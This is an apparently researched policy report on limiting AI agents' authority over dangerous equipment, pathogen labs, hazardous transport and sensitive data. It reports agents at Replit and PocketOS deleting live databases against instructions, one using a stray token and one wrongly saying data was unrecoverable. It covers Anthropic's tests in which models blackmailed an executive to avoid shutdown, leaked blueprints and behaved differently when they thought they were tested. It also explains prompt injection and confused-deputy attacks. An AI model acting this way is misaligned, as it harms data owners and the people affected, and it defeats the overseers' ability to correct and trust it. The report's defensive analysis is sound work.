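The recommendation is softer for AI that directly controls equipment. CISA and its partners advise owners to "limit" such control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic, owners can require a person to step in under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with one from a separate sensor.

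Their advice on access is easier to enforce because an inspector can check compliance by looking at the network. They say language models typically run in a company's business network, on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing connection back in.

Even an AI system that can only give advice may wear out operators with false alarms. The agencies want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 500 valves a day, one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, and the model wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others. Over 20 days, it raises about 100 false alarms for one real fault. Operators will learn that its alarms are nearly always wrong, even though it correctly clears 99% of healthy valves.

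Operators also lose skills they no longer use. The agencies recommend training them to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses and separate readings of vibration, temperature or voltage. The agencies also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. Manual control is of little use as a fallback if nobody has run the plant by hand for years, so a plant that relies on it has to schedule practice.

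One worked example in the guidance is less careful. It describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A missed fault would be more serious, especially if the owner has cut back on ordinary inspections because of the AI. The example's targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs could encourage that cut.

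The guidance is voluntary, but an owner can make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a purchase contract. For example, the contract can give the owner a right to switch off AI features and require the supplier to disclose signs that its AI can give improper advice.

### Why safety shutdown stays separate

Process plants usually have two sets of controllers. The ordinary control system keeps pressure, temperature and flow where the operators want them. A separate safety system, with its own sensors, controllers and valves, shuts the process down only when a reading becomes dangerous. Engineers separate the two so that the failure that causes the danger cannot also disable the shutdown. Layer of protection analysis depends on the same independence.

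Keeping the safety system separate from the control system also helps protect against faults caused by deliberate changes. Engineers often adjust the control system to improve production, and each adjustment might introduce a fault. They rarely change the safety system, and they test it after each change. An AI agent that optimises production belongs in the control system, where a mistake would not disable the safety shutdown.

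In 2017, intruders attacked a Saudi petrochemical plant whose safety controllers were not fully separated from the rest of its network. They reached the controllers through that network and installed malware, now known as Triton, that could have let them disable the plant's safety shutdown. A physical key switch on the controllers could have blocked reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed it. The attack was discovered because the malware made controllers trip and shut down part of the plant. An AI agent with access to both the network and the safety controllers would give an intruder a similar route without having to cross between networks.

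A rule that keeps AI out of safety systems has to define AI narrowly. The broad definition used by CISA and its partners covers older rule-based automation, including some safety shutdown systems. Under that definition, a rule that "AI shall not make safety decisions" could outlaw the automatic valve that stops a chlorine leak. A better rule would expressly allow fixed logic that engineers have tested, and would prohibit shutdown control by systems that learn from data or generate their own plans.

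### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

In the United States, the federal select agent rules restrict access to listed pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory may give a person access to one only after the FBI has done a security risk assessment and the government has approved that person. Congress tightened these controls after the anthrax mailings of 2001. Access to the most dangerous agents also requires an assessment of the person's suitability, which continues for as long as they have access.

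Under the rules, a person has access to a biological agent if they can carry, use or manipulate it, or can gain possession of it. On a natural reading, someone who remotely directs a robot handling anthrax can manipulate the agent and so needs approval, even if they never enter the laboratory.

The rules have no procedure for approving an AI agent that directs the same robot, because they cover "individuals". A cautious lawyer would conclude that the AI is not allowed access. Another could argue that the AI is laboratory equipment, like the robot, and that only the people who operate it need approval. Until the government chooses between these readings, a laboratory would be wise to treat everyone who can instruct the AI, or change its software, as having access to whatever its robots can reach.

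Two other parts of the rules work better when AI is involved. A laboratory needs specific government approval for certain experiments, such as deliberately making some listed pathogens resistant to drugs used against them, regardless of who or what designed the experiment. Each laboratory must also have a responsible official who is physically present. The rules expressly exclude presence by telephone or video, so this requirement would still apply if the laboratory had an AI manager.

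The select agent rules apply only to listed biological agents and toxins. Most laboratory work uses unlisted organisms and materials, so it needs no approval under these rules. A remote laboratory, which runs experiments on instructions that customers send over the internet, might therefore have no federal duty to vet its customers or their AI agents.

AI agents already direct laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a protein in a liquid mixture that contains the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%.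 People prepared and loaded the materials and monitored the equipment.

The work was harmless, and the result covers one protein and one production method. Software checked that each design could physically run before the robots began, but that kind of check would pass a dangerous experiment if the robots could carry it out.

In this experiment, the time needed for human review would depend on what the reviewer had to approve. Reviewing 36,000 mixtures at one minute each would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. Reviewing 580 plates at ten minutes each would take about 97 hours. Approving each of the six rounds would be manageable, but each approval would cover thousands of mixtures, too many to check individually. For hazardous work, a reviewer could instead approve the list of materials and the limits within which the AI may vary them, and the laboratory's software could reject anything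 outside those limits.

For scientific agents more generally, Tang and colleagues argued in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024) for combining human regulation, better-aligned agents and feedback from the agents' surroundings. For pathogens, the most practical form of human control may be a physical barrier. A laboratory can keep hazardous stocks in a locked freezer that its robots cannot open, so that an approved person has to load each sample. That person would need to know which experiment the sample is for to judge whether it should go ahead.

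### Driverless trucks and dangerous loads

For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads. In April 2025 it proposed rules that would admit heavy trucks in stages, starting with tests in which a safety driver sits in the cab. The proposal still excluded some loads, including hazardous materials and liquids in bulk tanks. The department revised the proposal several times, so a carrier should check the exclusions in the current text before planning a route.

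The exclusion allows only people to drive these loads, without requiring evidence that they drive them better. A driverless truck does not get tired or drunk, and it may well crash less often. The case for the exclusion is based on how bad the worst accident could be and on what a driver does after a crash, such as warning bystanders and telling firefighters what is in the tank. Its drawback is that driverless trucks build up no record with hazardous loads. Regulators could still learn how often the trucks crash from their record with ordinary freight, and that is most of what regulators need to know before reconsidering the exclusion.

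Federal trucking rules are written for human drivers. The person in charge of a truck carrying certain explosives must either be on it, awake and outside the sleeper berth, or be within 100 feet with a clear view of it. Drivers carrying hazardous materials must keep the shipping papers where they can reach them with the seat belt on. The driver of any heavy truck that stops on the road must set out warning devices within ten minutes.

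These rules do not mention AI, and they were not written to reserve driving for people. A company could try to meet some of them with a camera, an electronic document and a flashing light. Regulators should consider each rule's purpose before accepting a substitute. Firefighters may find electronic papers more useful than a folder in a burning cab, if they can open the papers without a signal. A camera is a poor replacement for a person guarding explosives, because it can record a theft but do little to stop it.

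### Two people on a train

Most chlorine that travels long distances in the United States goes by rail, where people disagree about how many crew members a train needs. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule that generally requires at least two, usually an engineer who drives and a conductor. The rule exempts some lower-risk operations, and railroads can apply to run others with one person if they submit a risk assessment. It is stricter for trains carrying large amounts of the most dangerous materials.

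Conductors share the work of running the train, unlike the second person in a nuclear two-person rule. They help watch for signals, handle the paperwork on hazardous cars, and walk back along a stopped train to find a fault. After a derailment, a conductor may be able to uncouple the undamaged cars so that the engineer can pull them away from a fire. Software could take over some of the watching for signals, but it could not walk along the train to find a fault.

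There is little evidence on whether a second crew member makes trains safer. In 2013 a parked oil train with a one-person crew rolled away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The engineer had set too few handbrakes before leaving the train for the night. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it. In 2019 the US Federal Railroad Administration abandoned an earlier crew-size proposal because it had no conclusive data that one-person crews were less safe. A federal court overturned that decision in 2021, and the agency later relied more on studies of what conductors do.

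Railroads argue that this is no basis for a national rule. They point to one-person trains in other countries and to positive train control, a system that can stop a train automatically before certain collisions and derailments. The FRA replied in effect that the lack of data is not evidence that one person is enough, since few American freight trains have run with a crew of one.

Collecting enough data to compare one-person and two-person trains might take a long time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two-person trains have two serious accidents per million miles and one-person trains have run 500,000 miles. If both kinds were equally safe, the one-person trains would be expected to have one accident on average. Two accidents would double the rate, but chance alone would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. Accidents that release chlorine are far rarer, so regulators may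 have to decide without a clear comparison.

The two sides also count costs differently. Most freight trains already had two people, so the FRA counted mainly the cost of risk assessments, applications and reports. The railroads count the wages they could save without the rule. Both figures are legitimate. The rule looks cheap now because nobody can yet run a train with one person, but it will become more expensive as automation improves and the potential wage savings grow.

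A larger crew does not guarantee safety either. In January 2005 a freight train carrying chlorine ran onto a siding in Graniteville, South Carolina, and hit a parked train, whose crew had left the track switch in the wrong position. A tank car ruptured and nine people died. More than one member of the parked train's crew could have checked the switch. A sensor that reported the switch's position to approaching trains would have been a better safeguard there than another crew member.

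## Sensitive data: access, disclosure and decisions about people

Copying a file is harder to detect than a chemical leak. When chlorine escapes from a tank car, the pressure drops and a detector can raise the alarm. A copied file stays where it was, so its owner may learn of the copy only when someone uses it, and by then it is too late to make the information secret again. A bank can limit the harm from a stolen card number by issuing a new one within days, but there is no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

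AI agents make this worse because they read so fast. Many offices that let every clerk open every file have relied on nobody having the time to open them all. As an illustration, a clerk who reads 250 words a minute for 1,600 hours a year reads 24 million words. Forty copies of an agent, each reading 10,000 words a minute, would read as much in an hour.

A rule for sensitive data should set separate limits on reading the data, releasing or deleting it, and using it to make decisions about people. For example, a hospital might want an agent to read a patient's whole record but still forbid it from emailing any of the record or choosing who gets treated first.

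### Clearance and need to know

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must find the person eligible, which is usually called granting a clearance. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires that particular information. The need to know ends with the task, even though the clearance can last for years. For example, an analyst who studies Russian submarines is not allowed to open a file on an informant in Brazil, even with a Top Secret clearance.

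Offices often check that someone has a clearance but neglect to check that they need the information for their job. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, held a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. Air Force investigators later found that some people in his unit knew he had been looking at intelligence his job did not require, and had not fully reported it.

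An AI agent cannot get a clearance or sign a nondisclosure agreement as a person would. Security officials can instead approve the computer system it runs on for data up to a certain level and check the clearances of its users. The need-to-know rule applies to an agent much as it does to a person, and may be easier to enforce, because software can check that each file belongs to the agent's current case before the agent opens it.

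Files that are harmless separately can also be sensitive when combined. Canteen orders, travel claims and leave records might together reveal the date of a military operation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result, but they leave both questions open. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is a draft from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

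Until there is a better solution, an office could give the agent's output the same label as the most sensitive file the agent read, and let only a person lower that label. This would not prevent the problem in the canteen example, where every file has a low label, so the office should also limit how many separate collections one agent can search.

### An agent's identity and credentials

Each user or program on a computer system has an identity, such as an account name. A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves that identity, and permissions determine what the identity may do. Many tokens grant access to anyone who presents them.

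NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes mistakes organisations make when giving agents access. Employees lend an agent their password, so whatever the agent does is logged as the employee's action. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave them in ordinary files, where other people or programs can find them. Some run the agent inside an employee's account, which lets it do everything the employee can. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the person or system that operates it.

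*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA, the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres, gives more detailed advice. It recommends keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent or key not on it. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and credentials should expire when the job is complete. The system should check permissions at every request, because a permission that was right when the agent started may be wrong an hour later.

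For example, a tax officer might open a taxpayer's case and ask the agent to check it. The system would issue a token that names the agent, the officer and the case, allows reading only, and expires after an hour. Whenever the agent requested a file, a separate server would compare the request with the token. If the agent asked for the tax return of the taxpayer's brother, the server would refuse and log the attempt, even if the agent had a good reason.

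Naming the officer in the token helps with what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program with more permissions to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its account allows it to, even though the insider's account does not. The remedy is to let an agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. If the agent may open 10,000 files and a clerk may open 40, the agent should be able to open at most those 40 when working for the clerk.

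Outsiders can also give an agent orders by hiding instructions in an email or document that it will read. This is called prompt injection, and filters catch only some of it. The programmer Simon Willison has warned against giving the same agent access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak the data, and removing any one blocks the leak. An agent at a tax office has to read both taxpayers' letters and their files, so the office should remove its ability to send data out.

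Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older software, which does the same thing every time. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the minimum access for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, but they have no answer yet. An agent may also find access that nobody meant to give it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations to expect agents to locate and exploit misconfigurations frequently. (It calls them "SI agents", for "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says will replace the term "artificial intelligence".) An office should therefore search its systems for forgotten keys before it gives an agent access.

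The May guidance also makes a much stricter recommendation, that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would keep agents out of every medical record. But the same agencies explain how to get human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks. The guidance is voluntary, and this recommendation works best as a default. An office that gives an agent sensitive data should be able to name the controls that justify the exception.

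### Agents that deleted or exposed data

In July 2025, a Replit agent that writes and runs software deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, Fortune (2025) reported. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent, and the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to change the live database. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. In response, Replit separated the databases its agent uses for development from live ones.

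The software company PocketOS had a worse accident on 24 April 2026, when an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent had been working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Gizmochina reports that it searched the company's code, found a token in a separate file and used it. PocketOS had intended the token for a limited function, but Techzine reports that it carried broad permissions.

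Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, notes that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Much of this comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. By any account, though, a token with fewer permissions would have prevented the accident.

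In both cases, deleting live data should have been reserved for people. Writing that in the agent's instructions was not enough, and a supervisor watching the screen could hardly have reacted within nine seconds. The rule would have worked if the database had blocked every deletion until a person confirmed it with a credential the agent could not reach. It would also help if the provider kept deleted data for a period such as a week, so that someone could undo the deletion.

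Backups need the same protection. Some weeks before the PocketOS accident, Anthropic's coding agent deleted the live systems and backups of the education site DataTalks.Club during a server move (OECD, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, 2026). Process engineers would not have counted either company's backups as a separate protection layer, because the same command or account could destroy both the data and its backups.

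Data can also leak through an agent that is working as intended. Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites and held tokens that gave it access to those customers' sales records. In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy records from more than 700 organisations, according to Google's security researchers. A chat agent needs to look up or add only one contact at a time, but the tokens also allowed bulk export. If the customers had reserved bulk export for a person, or capped how many records the agent could read per hour, the attackers would probably have got far less. Tokens that expired within minutes would also have helped.

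### Tests of what models do with secrets

The agents at Replit and PocketOS were apparently trying to finish their work. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested whether models would deliberately misuse what they had read. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers a job at an invented company, where they could read company email and send messages. In the best-known scenario, the model had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

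Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, every model leaked confidential blueprints to a competitor at least some of the time. Direct instructions against such behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it.

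These numbers do not predict how often an office agent will blackmail someone. The researchers built the scenarios to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal and placed the damaging facts where it would see them. They knew of no such case in real use. The models may have noticed that the situation was artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test.

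The experiment is better evidence of what access makes possible than of how often models would make such threats. The model could make its threat only because it could read an executive's private messages and send email without approval. Anthropic recommended that companies require human approval for irreversible actions and weigh the information a model can access against what it needs to know. For example, an agent that answers questions about deliveries does not need to read an executive's email, whatever its goals are.

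Newer models may behave better, but an office cannot rely on a good test result alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation.

Even a large improvement in models would leave some risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model used 36% of the stray credentials it found, like the token at PocketOS, and a newer one used only 3%. An agent running on the newer model that found 1,000 a year would still use about 30. An office should therefore remove stray credentials from places agents can reach, as well as choose a better model. It can also plant a few fake credentials that open nothing, and investigate whenever an agent tries to use one.

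### When software decides about a person

A change to a record can itself be a decision about someone. In an Australian case from August 2026, a customer asked an AI assistant to get him into gym classes. The assistant booked classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). Losing a place in a gym class matters little, but the same change to a hospital's waiting list could delay a patient's treatment.

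Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or a benefit would usually qualify, but recommending a film would not.

The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health records, only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows the use of the data for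 reasons of substantial public interest.

Germany uses the exception for laws in its tax system. Since 2017 its tax offices have been able to issue assessments entirely by computer when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. If taxpayers write an explanation in a free-text field on the return, it goes to a person. Taxpayers can therefore decide when a person should look at their return, and this adds little work for the office as long as most people leave the field empty.

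Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "accept" on each recommendation. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

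Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which the software and the employee belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

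In December 2023 the court rejected that argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's decision counted, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

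Under the ruling, a limit that reserves the last step for a person does not settle who made the decision, because that depends on how much the outcome relies on the software. If a tax office lets only its officers impose penalties but gives them a fraud score and no other evidence, it has probably left the decision with whoever built the score. The ruling's weakness is that it sets no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99% of cases surely meets the test, but the court did not say whether a bank that follows it in 70% does.

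A Dutch case shows how much harm a risk score can do when an official has no other information. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for review. A human official examined the high-scoring claims, but Amnesty International found that the official received no information about why their scores were high. The model was part of a larger scandal in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and the government resigned in 2021.

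### British and American rules

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to automate significant decisions about people, such as refusing a loan. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Restrictions similar to the old ones still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as when a hospital uses health records to automate treatment refusals.

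The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. Ministers could use this power to make the test clearer, or to accept a cursory review.

Some argue for loosening the rule because many people would rather have an answer in a minute than wait two weeks for an official who will probably agree with the computer. Letting people object afterwards also lets officials focus on disputed cases. But this only helps those who notice the mistake and know how to complain, and the people who depend most on a benefit are often the least able to do either. A successful appeal may also come too late for someone who has already lost their home. A human decision beforehand is therefore worth the delay mainly for refusals and penalties that cause immediate harm.

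The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

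The memorandum allows a machine to make the decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies. But it is broader than Article 22 in another respect, because AI can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the testing requirement by having a person approve the decisions. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or private companies, including private hospitals.

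Agencies also have some freedom to decide what counts as a principal basis. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That may be right for software that only sorts documents. But if managers interview only the ten applicants the software ranks highest, everyone else is rejected on the basis of the ranking. The European court's approach of examining what people do with a score seems a better guide here than the tool's stated purpose.

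### A permission table for a tax office

The table below sets limits for a hypothetical AI agent that helps officers check income tax returns. "Alone" means the agent may act without asking, and "approval" means the system blocks the action until an officer agrees. "Never" means the agent's account has no permission to take the action, even if an officer asks.

| Task | Permission | How the office enforces it |
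|---|---|---|
| Read the return and letters in a case assigned to its officer | Alone | A read-only token for that case, which expires after an hour |
| Compare the return with figures from the employer | Alone | The system supplies only the matching figures |
| Draft a letter to the taxpayer | Alone | The agent can save drafts but has no email account |
| Accept a return that matches the employer's figures, with a refund under a set sum | Alone, if the law allows it | Fixed software checks the match and the sum before paying |
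| Open the file of a relative or business partner | Approval | The officer records a reason, and the token covers that file only |
| Search all taxpayers for a pattern | Approval | A second officer approves the query, which returns case numbers without names |
| Send a letter or file outside the office | Approval | The officer reads it, checks the recipient and sends it |
| Correct a taxpayer's record | Approval | The system keeps the old version and the officer's name |
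| Refuse a refund, raise a tax bill or impose a penalty | Never | An officer decides from the documents and writes the reasons |
| Export records in bulk | Never | The database refuses the agent's account |
| Delete records, backups or logs | Never | Two administrators must confirm, with credentials stored elsewhere |
| Change its own permissions | Never | A separate system issues all tokens |

The table treats approving a refund differently from refusing one because a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while wrongly approving a small refund loses the office some money that it can ask for back. The cap on the refund amount limits what a fraudster could gain by learning what the agent approves, but the office would still need to look for many small frauds of the same type.

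The table lets the agent gather evidence for a penalty and point to the relevant pages, but not propose the penalty for an officer to approve. This restriction follows from SCHUFA and the Dutch scandal, since an officer who starts from a recommendation can easily end up adopting it. It also makes penalties slower. An office with thousands of identical late-filing penalties could reasonably automate them where the law permits, because a fixed rule can compare the filing date with the deadline without AI.

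Officers can keep up with approvals only if they are rare. If the agent handles 400 returns a day and 40 of them need a six-minute approval, the approvals take four hours of an officer's time. If officers also had to approve each of the 1,200 files the agent opens, at a minute each, they would need another 20 hours a day. NIST also warns that people who face too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. The token is a better way to control which files the agent opens, because it blocks the wrong ones without an officer's approval.

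A hospital could use much of the same table, but delay is more dangerous there. Many hospitals let a doctor override the access limits in an emergency, provided the doctor gives a reason and someone checks it later. An agent should not have that override, since it could then open any record by classifying a case as urgent. Instead, a doctor could use the override and give the agent an access token for that one patient.

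The hospital's agent could also alert a nurse to a dangerous combination of drugs without approval, because a false alert does little harm and a missed combination may kill the patient. It would need a doctor's approval to change the prescription. Moving a patient down the waiting list should be on the "never" list, even to make room for somebody who seems more urgent, because the patient who loses the place may not find out in time to object.

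## Testing whether the human check works, and when to change the limit

Every step marked "approval" in a permission table depends on the approver noticing when something is wrong. If a tax officer sends every letter the agent drafts without reading it, the approval step gives no protection. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people catch machines' mistakes. The results indicate where a check is likely to fail, but they vary so much with the task and the reviewer that an employer has to test its own staff.

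### Early cockpit experiments

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes one of the best-known early experiments. Students did a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always right and the computer usually was, but a few times it didn't prompt them when it should have. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students with only the gauges responded to 97%. When the computer recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

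People make an error of omission when they miss an event because the computer gave no prompt, and an error of commission when they follow its wrong advice. The same researchers and a colleague, Rosenblatt, tested remedies for both in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Pairs of people made both errors as often as people working alone, which is evidence against relying on a two-person rule when both people look at the same screen. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A chlorine operator with such training might reject the agent's bad advice and still overlook the frayed hose that the agent never mentioned.

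These results are old, and they come from students who had nothing at stake and used computers that gave simple prompts. The 59% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for a trained operator supervising a current model.

### Judging whether an aircraft is hostile

Later experiments examined who defers to a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

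People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. An hour's introduction to AI might therefore make reviewers trust AI advice more.

Changing an answer can be reasonable, because some of the advice was right and someone who is guessing has good reason to take it. In the practice rounds, the average person correctly identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than tossing a coin.

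Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. The cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often. They were also more likely to follow a well-tested adviser, switching 8.5% of the time when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was unfinished. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

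The researchers think military training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had less reason to change their minds because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the public. Either way, an employer should choose reviewers who can do the work without the machine, and should tell them how thoroughly it has been tested.

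A very accurate system may be harder to supervise than a mediocre one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer mistakes and will probably become worse at catching them.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

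Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and came mainly from tasks where a decision had to be made. Tasks where something had to be created, such as a text, showed gains.

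How well people and AI did together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%, because people who knew the subject could tell when to accept the AI's answer.

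The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before current models, and the AI now does better in many more of these comparisons. If the pattern holds, adding a human approver will more often lower average accuracy, which is a reason not to reserve routine classification for people. This reason is weaker for the chlorine valve, because the operator can inspect a hose that the agent cannot see.

### Approval fatigue

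Software developers probably approve more AI actions than anyone else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and stopped paying close attention to them, which it calls "approval fatigue." By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

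Users approved 97% of the agent's requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Rejecting a plan may also only mean asking for changes. Still, people seem to think harder about one proposal they can understand than about another command after dozens of others.

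Anthropic also tested reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on any computer. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate AI system that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

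The published counts also show that the human check added little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers should have stopped about 16. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, so they would not count as independent protection layers.

Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers were also working on someone else's project, and an engineer guarding her own company's database would presumably take more care. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment is strong evidence against asking one person to approve hundreds of small steps, but it provides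 little evidence about a ten-minute inspection that an operator does twice a day.

### The Patriot shootdowns

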